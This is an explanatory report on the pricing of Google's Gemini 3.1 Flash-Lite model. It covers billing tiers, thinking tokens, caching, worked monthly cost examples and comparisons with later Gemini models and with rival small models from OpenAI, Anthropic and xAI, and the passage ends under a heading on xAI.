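# Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite pricing and Google's position in the low-cost model market

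## The model, its price and how developers are billed

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a small, fast language model that Google sells to software developers. Google released it on 3 March 2026 at $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. A token is the billing unit for text, images, audio and video, and equals roughly three quarters of a word in English text. The model ranks below the larger Flash and Pro models in Google's Gemini 3 family, and Google designed it for simple, high-volume tasks. Developers' programs send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). They often send millions of requests a month, and ten million requests at a hundredth of a cent each cost $1,000.

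Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Pro but more expensive than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In its launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, Google (2026) presented the model as the most cost-efficient in the Gemini 3 series. Willison (2026), an independent developer, put its price at one eighth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's in a note published the same day, also titled *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cost $0.10 for input and $0.40 for output on Google Cloud, so developers who switched to the new model paid 2.5 times as much per input token and 3.75 times as much per output token.

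### What the model does

Google first offered the model as a preview, which meant that Google could still change it and allowed fewer requests. On 7 May 2026 Google made the model generally available, meaning it considered the model stable enough for production use, and on 25 May it shut down the preview version. The price stayed the same. Developers could buy access through the Gemini API, which has a web workbench called AI Studio, or through Google Cloud's platform for businesses, which was called Vertex AI at launch and Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform by May.

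The model accepts text, images, audio, video and PDF documents, and returns only text. Its context window, the most input it can take in a single request, is 1,048,576 tokens, or about 750,000 English words. Each answer can be up to 65,536 tokens long. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google based the model on Gemini 3 Pro, which has a mixture-of-experts architecture. This means that only some of the model's parameters (the numerical values set during training) are active for any one prompt, which makes it cheaper to run.

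Developers can also choose how much the model reasons before it answers. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* lists four thinking levels: minimal, low, medium and high. At higher levels the model generates more intermediate reasoning, which can help on harder tasks but makes the reply slower and, under the billing rules described below, more expensive.

The model is intended mostly for routine tasks. Google's developer guide, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, lists translation of chat messages, reviews and support tickets, transcription of recordings, summaries of PDFs, and data extraction. In its extraction example, the model takes a customer's complaint that a pair of boots runs too small and returns the aspect of the product at issue, a supporting quotation, a sentiment score from one to five, and a yes-or-no flag for return risk. SiliconANGLE gave the example of an online marketplace that uses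 the model to translate sellers' listings and block those that break its rules.

Another use is routing, in which a cheap model sorts requests so that an expensive one handles only the hard ones. Google's open-source command-line tool, Gemini CLI, uses Flash-Lite to classify each task as simple or complex, then passes it to Flash or Pro. *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is now generally available on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) described a similar arrangement at OffDeal, which makes an AI agent for investment bankers. Flash-Lite answers set questions about each email, and the answers determine which other AI agents start work. Google also pitched the model for more demanding jobs, such as building dashboards and simulations, but the price has to suit the bulk work.

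### What Google charges for

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens. Common short words usually make one token each and rarer words several. Google Cloud's rule of thumb, published for its Gemini 2.0 models, is four characters per token. Images and audio are also converted into tokens. An image at the default resolution takes 1,120 tokens on Flash-Lite, so a thousand product photographs cost 28 cents to send. Google Cloud limits audio to about 8.4 hours, or a million tokens. Audio tokens cost $0.50 per million, twice the text rate, or roughly six cents per hour of audio.

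Google charges separately for input and output. The model's list price, meaning the published standard price before any discount, is $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, or $0.25/$1.50 for short. Input is everything the developer sends, including the instructions, the document or message, and any earlier turns of a conversation. Output is everything the model generates.

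Output costs six times as much as input, and much of the gap comes from how these models run. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chips can process its tokens in parallel. The model has to generate the answer one token at a time because each token depends on those before it, so a 500-token answer normally takes about 500 passes in sequence. On each pass, the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory, whether they are processing one token or thousands. Providers reduce this inefficiency by processing many customers' requests together, but an output token still takes more hardware time than an input token. This difference doesn't determine the exact price ratio, and Google charged four times as much for output as for input on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

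The shares of the bill that come from input and output depend on the task. A translation is about as long as its original, but output is priced higher per token, so it makes up about 86% of the bill. A moderation check may take in a long listing and return a single word, so nearly all the cost is input.

Thinking tokens are the tokens the model generates while it reasons, before the visible answer. Google bills them at the output price. The thinking level changes the number of tokens, not the price of each, so two developers who send identical prompts and receive identical answers can get quite different bills.

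Analysts often compare models by blended price, a weighted average of the input and output prices. At a common ratio of three input tokens to one output token, Flash-Lite's blended price is (3 × $0.25 + $1.50) ÷ 4, or about $0.56 per million tokens. This figure is accurate only for developers whose traffic has that ratio.

### The full price list

Google sells the model in four service tiers that differ in price, speed and reliability. The rates below are in US dollars per million tokens, except those for storage and search.

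| Charge | Standard | Batch | Flex | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, image or video input | $0.25 | $0.125 | $0.125 | $0.45 |
| Audio input | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.90 |
| Output, including thinking tokens | $1.50 | $0.75 | $0.75 | $2.70 |
| Cached text, image or video input | $0.025 | $0.0125 | $0.0125 | $0.045 |
| Cached audio input | $0.05 | $0.025 | $0.025 | $0.09 |
| Cache storage, per million tokens per hour | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.80 |
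| Google Search or Maps queries, per 1,000, after a free allowance | $14 | $14 | $14 | $14 |

Business customers on Google Cloud pay the same token rates, except that since 1 July 2026 they have paid 10% more when they use a regional endpoint instead of the global one. A regional endpoint keeps requests within a chosen area, such as the European Union. Google Cloud does not charge for failed requests. Flash-Lite has no surcharge for long prompts, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro's input price doubles once a prompt passes 200,000 tokens. Filling Flash-Lite's entire context window costs about 26 cents.

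Cached input is repeated prompt text that Google stores so that the model does not have to process it again. It costs a tenth of the normal input price, but Google also charges for storage by the hour, so the saving depends on how often the text is reused. For example, sending a 100,000-token product manual with every question costs 2.5 cents a question. Caching the manual reduces that to a quarter of a cent, plus ten cents for each hour of storage, so it saves money only if the developer sends at least about five questions an hour.

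Batch and Flex both cost half the Standard price. With Batch, the developer submits a file of requests and checks back later for the results. Flex takes one request at a time over the ordinary connection, and the developer's program waits for each reply. According to Google's *Flex inference*, the Flex discount comes with variable delays and best-effort availability. Flex is more practical for an agent that works through a task in steps, since each step needs the reply to the one before. A shop that wants to recheck a million old listings overnight can use Batch.

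Google serves Priority requests ahead of Standard and Flex traffic, but charges a premium for them. The premium is 75% to 100% across Google's models, according to its *Priority inference*, and 80% for Flash-Lite. Google also caps each customer's Priority traffic. According to *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* (Loher and Harrirou, 2026), Google handles requests above the cap at the Standard tier instead of refusing them, and labels each reply with the tier that served it. When Priority launched, only projects on Google's top two paid account levels could use it.

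Google introduced Flex and Priority on 1 April 2026, four weeks after the model launched, according to its release notes. Until then, developers who wanted the half-price rate had to use Batch and build a separate system around it.

Google charges separately for grounding, which lets the model look things up in Google Search or Google Maps before it answers. Paying customers get 5,000 free grounded prompts a month, shared across all their Gemini 3 models, and then pay $14 per 1,000 queries. One prompt can trigger several billable queries.

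Google also offers a free tier, which has no charge for input or output tokens but lacks caching and grounding. Google may use content that developers send through the free tier to improve its products, which it does not do on the paid tier. The free tier suits prototypes but is a poor fit for a company that handles its customers' private messages.

In December 2026 Google Cloud still listed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at its launch price of $0.25/$1.50, alongside the much more expensive models of its new Gemini 4 family. Google had released a successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, on 21 July, which Google Cloud listed at $0.30/$2.50. Google's release notes from 27 October to 3 December, as reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, contain no retirement notice for the older model, and Google Cloud has set 7 May 2027 as the earliest date it might withdraw support.

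### From price to bill

For a developer who uses neither caching nor search, the bill follows from one line of arithmetic:

bill = input price × input tokens + output price × (visible output tokens + thinking tokens)

Suppose a marketplace uses Flash-Lite to check sellers' listings against its rules, sending 10 million requests a month. Each request contains 800 input tokens, or about 600 words, covering the listing and the rules. Each visible answer is 50 tokens, enough for a verdict and a one-sentence reason. That adds up to 8 billion input tokens and 0.5 billion visible output tokens a month. At Standard rates, the input costs $2,000 and the output $750, for a total of $2,750. Output makes up 6% of the tokens but 27% of the bill. If the marketplace can wait for its answers, using Batch reduces the total to $1,375.

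A single request in this workload costs less than 0.03 cents, while one search query costs 1.4 cents, about fifty times as much. If every request triggered one query, the marketplace would owe nearly $140,000 a month for search on top of $2,750 for tokens. At this scale, grounding makes sense only for the small share of requests that need fresh information.

Thinking changes the bill less, but its effect is easier to overlook because the extra tokens are not part of the visible answer. If the model generates 300 thinking tokens per request, a modest amount, that adds 3 billion tokens at the output price, or $4,500, and raises the Standard bill from $2,750 to $7,250.

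| Monthly bill for 10 million requests | No thinking tokens | 300 thinking tokens per request |
|---|---|---|
| Batch or Flex | $1,375 | $3,625 |
| Standard | $2,750 | $7,250 |
| Priority | $4,950 | $13,050 |

The thinking in this example costs more than the prompts and visible answers combined. It also makes the blended price of $0.56 per million tokens an unreliable guide to what the marketplace pays. At the same list price, the marketplace pays an average of $0.32 per million tokens without thinking and $0.63 with it.

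Each additional thinking token per request adds $15 to the monthly Standard bill, and about 183 more per request would double it. The number depends on the task and the thinking level, so a developer cannot work out the bill from the price list alone. Google Cloud reports the number in a field named "thoughts" in the data returned with each reply, and a trial run of a few thousand typical requests will give a usable average.

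## Google's published prices for its small models

Google sells most of its small Gemini models under two names, Flash and the cheaper Flash-Lite. Every new Flash-Lite has cost more than the one before it. Flash prices also rose with each generation until July 2026, when Google lowered the price of output. By August, it was temporarily selling its newest Flash models at half price.

The table gives the Gemini API's Standard prices for text, in dollars per million tokens. The last column compares each model's price with that of the previous model in its line, excluding introductory prices (temporary lower prices with an announced end date). In this comparison, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B counts as the first Flash-Lite, although it predates the name.

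| Released | Model | List price (input/output) | Change in input price, output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.0375/$0.15 | – |
| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $0.075/$0.30 | 2×, 2× |
| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10/$0.40 | 1.33×, 1.33× |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | $0.15/$3.50 with thinking, $0.15/$0.60 without | 1.5×, 8.75× or 1.5× |
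| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30/$2.50 | 2×, 0.71× or 4.17× |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10/$0.40 | 1.33×, 1.33× |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | $0.50/$3.00 | 1.67×, 1.2× |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25/$1.50 | 2.5×, 3.75× |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50/$9.00 | 3×, 3× |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | $1.50/$7.50 ($0.75/$3.75 until 31 December 2026) | 1×, 0.83× |
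| July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30/$2.50 | 1.2×, 1.67× |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | $1.50/$7.50 ($0.75/$3.75 until 31 December 2026) | 1×, 1× |
| By mid-September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | $1.50/$7.50 ($0.75/$3.75 until 31 December 2026) | 1×, 1× |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50/$7.50 | 1×, 1× |

### From 1.5 Flash-8B to 2.5 Flash-Lite

Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B was a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, with about eight billion parameters. It cost $0.0375/$0.15 for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and twice as much for longer ones. Every later model in the table costs at least double the lower price.

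Google aimed 2.0 Flash-Lite at developers who liked the price and speed of 1.5 Flash. Its announcement, which Willison quoted in February 2025, promised better quality at the same speed and cost. The first Flash-Lite therefore kept 1.5 Flash's price of $0.075/$0.30, half that of GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's small model at the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost a third more, at $0.10/$0.40. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists a higher price for business customers, $0.15/$0.60 for 2.0 Flash.

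Gemini 2.5 Flash was Google's first hybrid reasoning model, meaning that developers could turn its thinking on or off. In the April 2025 preview, as Willison explained, input cost $0.15 either way, but output cost $3.50 with thinking on and $0.60 with it off. In June, Google stopped pricing the two modes differently and charged $0.30 for input and $2.50 for output.

That change doubled the input price and quadrupled the output price for developers who left thinking off, raising the monthly bill for the example workload of 10 million listing checks from $1,500 to $3,650. Developers who used thinking paid $0.15 more per million input tokens but $1 less per million output tokens, so they saved money whenever their output, including thinking, exceeded 15% of their input. With 800 input tokens per request, that threshold is 120 output tokens. At 300 thinking tokens per request, the example workload's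 monthly bill fell from $13,450 to $11,150.

This is the only case in the table where Google raised the price of a model already in use, and that model was still a preview. The other increases came with new models, so developers paid more only when they switched, either by choice or because Google withdrew the old model.

Also in June 2025, Google previewed 2.5 Flash-Lite at $0.10/$0.40, which gave developers who did not need thinking a cheaper option. It cost a third more than 2.0 Flash-Lite and the same as 2.0 Flash.

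### Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite

Gemini 3 Flash cost two thirds more than 2.5 Flash for input and a fifth more for output. It was the cheapest Gemini 3 model until Google released 3.1 Flash-Lite in March 2026. For both input and output, 3.1 Flash-Lite cost half as much as 3 Flash and one eighth as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cost 17% less than 2.5 Flash for input and 40% less for output, which made the example workload $900 a month cheaper. The same workload cost $1,750 a month more than it did on 2.5 Flash-Lite. The comparison with 2.5 Flash is relevant only if 3.1 Flash-Lite is good enough to replace it in a developer's work, which can't be judged from prices.

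The increase over 2.5 Flash-Lite also depended on the share of output in the task. A one-word moderation check cost about 2.5 times as much as before, the example workload 2.75 times as much and a translation 3.5 times as much.

Search, by contrast, became cheaper, at least for heavy users. On its May 2026 price page, Google charged $35 per 1,000 grounded prompts on the 2.5 Flash models, after a free allowance of 1,500 a day. Beyond the free allowances, the Gemini 3 rate of $14 per 1,000 queries is lower if a prompt triggers fewer than 2.5 queries on average. A small application can still pay more, because the Gemini 3 allowance is only 5,000 prompts a month. An application that sends 1,500 grounded prompts a day, each triggering one query, would have paid nothing for search on 2.5 Flash-Lite but would pay about $560 a month on 3.1 Flash-Lite.

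### The 3.5 Flash increase

On 19 May 2026 Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash at $1.50/$9.00, the largest dollar increase in the table. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* that the model cost three times as much as 3 Flash and six times as much as 3.1 Flash-Lite. Its price was three quarters of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The example workload would cost $5,500 a month on 3 Flash, $16,500 on 3.5 Flash and $22,000 on 3.1 Pro.

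Until then, developers could expect a Flash model to cost a small fraction of the Pro price. Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a quarter as much as 2.5 Pro for both input and output, and the ratio was still a quarter in the Gemini 3 generation.

Willison saw the increase as part of a trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 1.46 times as much as Opus 4.6 after he adjusted for a change in how it splits text into tokens. It felt to him as if all three labs were starting to "probe the price tolerance of their API customers". He also found it interesting that Google was putting such an expensive model into its own free products, including the Gemini app and AI Mode in Google Search.

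He infers this explanation from prices, which would also have risen if the new models simply cost more to run. But Google's next move fits his explanation reasonably well. On 21 July, nine weeks after the increase, Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash. *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Doshi, 2026) announced it together with a new Flash-Lite. The standard output price for 3.6 Flash was $7.50, down from $9.00, while the input price stayed at $1.50.

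The cut lowered the monthly cost of the example workload, which is mostly input, by less than 5%, to $15,750 at standard prices. A job that used mostly thinking tokens would cost close to 17% less. Even after the cut, 3.6 Flash cost three times as much as 3 Flash for input and two and a half times as much for output. Google Cloud still listed 3 Flash at $0.50/$3.00 at the end of November.

### How the names moved up in price

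Google raised its Flash-Lite prices again in July with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which cost 20% more than 3.1 Flash-Lite for input and 67% more for output. The new price of $0.30/$2.50 matched the one Google had set for 2.5 Flash thirteen months earlier, in June 2025.

Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite launched at the price of 1.5 Flash, and 2.5 Flash-Lite launched at the price of 2.0 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite instead launched at a price between those of 2.5 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Flash, at $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens.

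| Price | First sold as | Later sold as |
|---|---|---|
| $0.075/$0.30 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite |
| $0.10/$0.40 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| $0.30/$2.50 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |

A developer who always uses the newest model in the Flash-Lite line now pays eight times as much for input as in October 2024, and nearly seventeen times as much for output. But one who budgeted for $0.30/$2.50 in mid-2025 can get a newer model today at the same rate.

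But renaming doesn't explain the whole increase, because the cheapest model in each generation also became more expensive. Its input price rose from $0.0375 to $0.075, then $0.10, then $0.25. Google has not released a Gemini 3 text model at $0.10/$0.40, so developers who wanted that price at the end of November had to stay with 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google Cloud still listed.

Audio is an exception to the general rise in prices. Google charges $0.30 for both audio and text input on 3.5 Flash-Lite, whereas audio cost $0.50 on 3.1 Flash-Lite and $1.00 on 2.5 Flash. For transcription, 3.5 Flash-Lite is cheaper than 3.1 Flash-Lite if output, including any thinking, is less than a fifth of input. Google's price estimates for live transcription are based on 25 audio tokens per second and 175 text tokens per minute, so the transcript is about 12% of the input.

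### Introductory prices

By August 2026 Google had temporarily halved the price of its newest Flash models. Its price page that month listed 3.6 Flash and the new 3.7 Flash at $0.75/$3.75 through 31 December, and at $1.50/$7.50 from 1 January 2027. Google later added Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same terms. The notice on Google Cloud's price page mentions only 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, but the price table gives 3.6 Flash the same discount.

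The offer excluded 3.5 Flash, which stayed at $1.50/$9.00. Developers still using it were paying twice as much for input and 2.4 times as much for output as they would on any of its three successors. Even at half price, 3.8 Flash is still more expensive than Flash was before May, costing 50% more than 3 Flash for input and 25% more for output.

On the Gemini API, the discount also applies to caching and to the Batch, Flex and Priority tiers. On Google Cloud, Google instead refunds half of the customer's net spending on the model as credits.

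For a few months, this makes Flash affordable for some Flash-Lite customers. Until 31 December, the example workload costs about $3,940 a month on 3.8 Flash with Batch, only 8% more than on 3.5 Flash-Lite at the Standard rate. A marketplace that can wait for its results could switch to the larger model at that price, although using Batch with Flash-Lite would halve its current bill to $1,825. In January the Batch price of 3.8 Flash doubles, so it will no longer be close to the Standard price of 3.5 Flash-Lite.

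In the second half of 2026, Google also offered its 3.8 text-to-speech models at half price until the end of December, and two of its large Gemini 4 models at half price until the end of November. A developer budgeting for 2027 has to use the full prices that apply after the discounts end. For the example workload on 3.8 Flash at the Standard tier, that means $15,750 a month, up from $7,875.

### Gemini 4 Hydrogen

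Google named the Gemini 4 models after chemical elements. It released the cheapest, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, in November 2026 at $1.50/$7.50. Google Cloud's price list had no Gemini 4 Flash-Lite at the end of that month. The only Gemini 4 models on it were Hydrogen, the larger Neon, Carbon and Argon, and variants for cybersecurity work.

Hydrogen's price matches the standard price of 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, so it is closer to a new Flash than to a new Flash-Lite. It costs six times as much as 3.1 Flash-Lite for input and five times as much for output. Google presents it as a model for everyday work, or for writing and testing code while Carbon or Argon is used for harder design decisions. It is also the new free-tier model, and Google uses it for AI features in Search.

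Willison (2026) found the new family's pricing confusing. Carbon and Argon launched at $2.00/$10.00, so Hydrogen, supposedly the cheap model, cost only 25% less than either. He thought their drawings differed starkly in quality for models so close in price. On 1 December, the prices of Carbon and Argon doubled to $4.00/$20.00, as Google had announced. Hydrogen's price stayed the same, which made it 62.5% cheaper than either.

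Google also changed how it charges for repeated text. Cached input on Hydrogen costs $0.075 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal input price, compared with a tenth on the Gemini 3 models. From 12 January 2027, Google will also charge $1.875 per million tokens to write text to the cache, 25% more than sending it normally. With both charges in force, and excluding any storage fee, caching a document saves money from the second use, because writing it and reading it back once costs $1.95 per million tokens, while sending it twice costs $3.00.

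### The example workload on each Flash-Lite

The table below shows what the example workload costs at each generation's prices, without thinking tokens. It assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens, which isn't always true.

| Model | Input | Output | Monthly bill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $300 | $75 | $375 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $600 | $150 | $750 | +100% |
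| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $800 | $200 | $1,000 | +33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $2,000 | $750 | $2,750 | +175% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $2,400 | $1,250 | $3,650 | +33% |

The step to 3.1 Flash-Lite is by far the largest. It added $1,750 a month, more than all the other increases put together.

Output has also grown from 20% of this bill to 34%. An output token cost four times as much as an input token through 2.5 Flash-Lite, six times as much on 3.1 Flash-Lite, and more than eight times as much on 3.5 Flash-Lite. On Flash, the ratio fell from more than eight on 2.5 Flash to six on 3 Flash and five on 3.6 Flash.

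This matters most to developers who turn thinking on, because thinking tokens are billed as output. With 300 thinking tokens per request, the workload costs $2,200 a month on 2.5 Flash-Lite, $7,250 on 3.1 Flash-Lite and $11,150 on 3.5 Flash-Lite. The bill on 3.5 Flash-Lite is about five times the bill on 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 3.65 times without thinking.

### Gemini Decision 1

On 11 November 2026 Google began selling Gemini Decision 1, a model with no output charge. According to Willison, it costs $0.10 per million input tokens. Choi and Yu (2026), in *Gemini Decisions API*, introduced it as a fast way to get calibrated decisions about text, images and other media. It takes a document, picture or recording and a list of questions, and returns probabilities and scores instead of written text.

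TrustList's *Gemini Decision 1* (2026), an entry in a software directory, describes three kinds of question that developers can ask the model. For a yes-or-no question, the model returns the probability that the answer is yes. For a multiple-choice question, it chooses among 2 to 255 options. For a rubric, such as a five-step scale of severity, it returns a weighted score and the probability of each step. One request can include up to 1,000 questions about up to 256,000 tokens of input, and Google bills that input only once.

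Willison tried it on a video of a giant robot walking through New York. The model gave a 92% probability that the video contained a robot, 5% that it contained a dragon, and 8% that it was set in France. Two competing decision models, from OpenAI and a company called Jev, answered yes-or-no questions with only a 1 or 0.

A model's probabilities are useful to a business if they are well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the statements it rates 90% likely are true. A marketplace could then automatically remove listings that score above 95%, send those between 50% and 95% to a person, and let the rest through. Google's name for the product implies that it is calibrated, and a developer can test this on a few thousand listings that people have already judged.

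Decision 1 has no output price because, according to Google, it reads the input and produces all its answers in a single pass. This leaves no sequence of output tokens to bill and no thinking to add to the cost.

The example workload would cost $800 a month on Decision 1, compared with $2,750 on 3.1 Flash-Lite. Part of that saving comes from omitting the one-sentence reason for each verdict. If the marketplace asked 3.1 Flash-Lite for only a two-token verdict, it would pay $2,030 a month, so Decision 1 is about 60% cheaper for the same job.

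The marketplace could also run every listing through Decision 1 and send only the 5% that break a rule to 3.1 Flash-Lite for an explanation. The second step would add about $140, for a total of roughly $940 a month, slightly less than the whole job would cost on 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Decision 1 has the same input price as 2.5 Flash-Lite, so Google has brought back its 2025 input rate for part of Flash-Lite's work. Decision 1 handles moderation, sorting and routing, which were among the main uses that Google and its customers described for 3.1 Flash-Lite. It can't translate a review, summarise a PDF or draft a reply. The cheapest Gemini 3 model for those jobs is still 3.1 Flash-Lite, at $0.25/$1.50.

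## Published prices of small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

When Google launched Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in March 2026, it was slightly cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, much cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and more expensive than xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released small models at $0.10/$0.50, less than half of Flash-Lite's price, and xAI no longer sells a cheap one. All the models compared here are closed, so developers can't download them and have to pay for access.

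### The rivals in Google's launch table

The table in Google's launch post compared the new model with those three competitors and Google's own 2.5 Flash-Lite, but omitted GPT-5 nano, the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The table below adds GPT-5 nano and shows what the example workload of 10 million listing checks a month would have cost on each model, without thinking tokens.

| Model, March 2026 | List price (input/output) | Monthly bill |
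|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (not in Google's table) | $0.05/$0.40 | $600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10/$0.40 | $1,000 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | $0.20/$0.50 | $1,850 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25/$1.50 | $2,750 |
| GPT-5 mini | $0.25/$2.00 | $3,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00/$5.00 | $10,500 |

The two OpenAI prices appear in a December 2025 snapshot by Metronome, a billing software company, and in a September 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Pricing*, so they almost certainly applied in March. The Grok price comes from a table that the technology news site VentureBeat published at the launch, and it matches the price that xAI's *Grok 4 Fast* gives for the previous model.

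Excluding Google's own older models, 3.1 Flash-Lite was the second cheapest of the four companies' models in Google's table. For this workload, it cost 8% less than GPT-5 mini and about a quarter as much as Haiku 4.5. Adding GPT-5 nano to the comparison moves Flash-Lite down to third, at more than four and a half times nano's cost.

Leaving out nano doesn't make anything in Google's post false. Google called the model the most cost-efficient in the Gemini 3 series and said it was priced at a fraction of what larger models cost, and nano's price affects neither claim. Choosing GPT-5 mini for the comparison is also reasonable if mini is closer to 3.1 Flash-Lite in ability. But Google recommended Flash-Lite for bulk jobs such as moderation and translation, and a developer seeking the lowest price for those jobs would have considered nano too. The previous Flash-Lite was much closer to nano in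 price, with the same output price and twice the input price.

VentureBeat left out GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, and one of its headings wrongly described 3.1 Flash-Lite as cheaper than 2.5 Flash-Lite. It also ranked models by the sum of their input and output prices. That sum is a fair measure for translation, where input and output are about equally long, and it makes 3.1 Flash-Lite two and a half times as expensive as Grok 4.1 Fast. For the listing checks, which are mostly input, 3.1 Flash-Lite cost about one and a half times as much.

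### OpenAI's small models

OpenAI also raised its prices in March. According to VePrompts' price page *OpenAI*, the company released GPT-5.4 nano at $0.20/$1.25 on 17 March, two weeks after Google's launch. That was four times GPT-5 nano's input price and about three times its output price. GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75/$4.50, which raised the example bill for OpenAI's mini models from $3,000 to $8,250. The bill rose by the same factor, 2.75, from 2.5 Flash-Lite to 3.1 Flash-Lite.

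In July OpenAI replaced the mini and nano names. The smallest GPT-5.6 model was Luna, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes as roughly equivalent to the earlier nano models. Luna launched at $1.00/$6.00, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted by Willison. This made it more expensive than Haiku 4.5, and its input price was twenty times that of GPT-5 nano.

| OpenAI's smallest model | List price (input/output) | Monthly bill |
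|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | $0.05/$0.40 | $600 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, March 2026 | $0.20/$1.25 | $2,225 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, at launch in July 2026 | $1.00/$6.00 | $11,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from 30 July 2026 | $0.20/$1.20 | $2,200 |
| GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | $0.10/$0.50 | $1,050 |

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite while Luna was still at its launch price. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), compares the model's price of $0.30/$2.50 with those of GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku 4.5. The example workload costs $3,650 on the Google model, less than half its cost on either rival. Google again left out OpenAI's nano, which was cheaper at $2,225 for the same workload.

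Nine days later, on 30 July, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that this came three weeks after launch, while price cuts often come months after. OpenAI attributed the cut to more efficient systems for running the models. Axios also mentioned pressure from cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download.

OpenAI probably lowered its prices at least partly by giving up a wide margin in the launch price. It attributed the lower prices to years of improvements in how it builds and serves its models, but most of those gains would already have been in place at the beginning of July, when it was charging five times as much.

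OpenAI halved the input price again on 22 September with GPT-6 Luna and cut the output price by 58%. A spokesperson confirmed that the new rates were permanent (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). OpenAI's next major release, in November, included two larger models but no new Luna (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

Even after these cuts, the example workload costs 75% more on OpenAI's smallest current model than it did on GPT-5 nano. Over the same period, the bill for that workload on Google's newest Flash-Lite rose by 265%. Developers could also avoid OpenAI's increase for a long time by staying on GPT-5 nano, which CostBench's price tracker, *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*, still listed at its original price on 10 October.

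### Anthropic's Haiku models

Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest. In October 2025, Anthropic priced Haiku 4.5 at $1.00 per million input tokens and $5.00 per million output tokens (*Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*). It kept that price for almost a year, so Google could easily undercut it in March 2026.

Anthropic replaced it on 7 October 2026 with Haiku 5.5, at $0.10/$0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that these prices matched those of GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. The example bill fell from $10,500 to $1,050. In March the workload cost almost four times as much on Anthropic's cheapest model as on 3.1 Flash-Lite, and it now costs less than half as much.

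The real saving is somewhat smaller than 90% because Haiku 5.5 splits text into tokens differently. Willison found that the same long prompt used about 1.25 times as many tokens as on Haiku 4.5. If that ratio held for the listings and the answers, the bill would be about $1,310. For prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, the price per token fell by only half, to $0.50/$2.50. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5* that Anthropic put such prompts at about a tenth of earlier requests and that the overall reduction was around 75%. Long prompts lower the average reduction disproportionately because each one contains so many tokens.

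Developers also can't turn off Haiku 5.5's reasoning, so a cost estimate that leaves out thinking tokens is a minimum. With 300 thinking tokens per request, the example workload would cost $2,550, still slightly less than 3.1 Flash-Lite with no thinking.

### xAI's withdrawal of Grok 4.1 Fast

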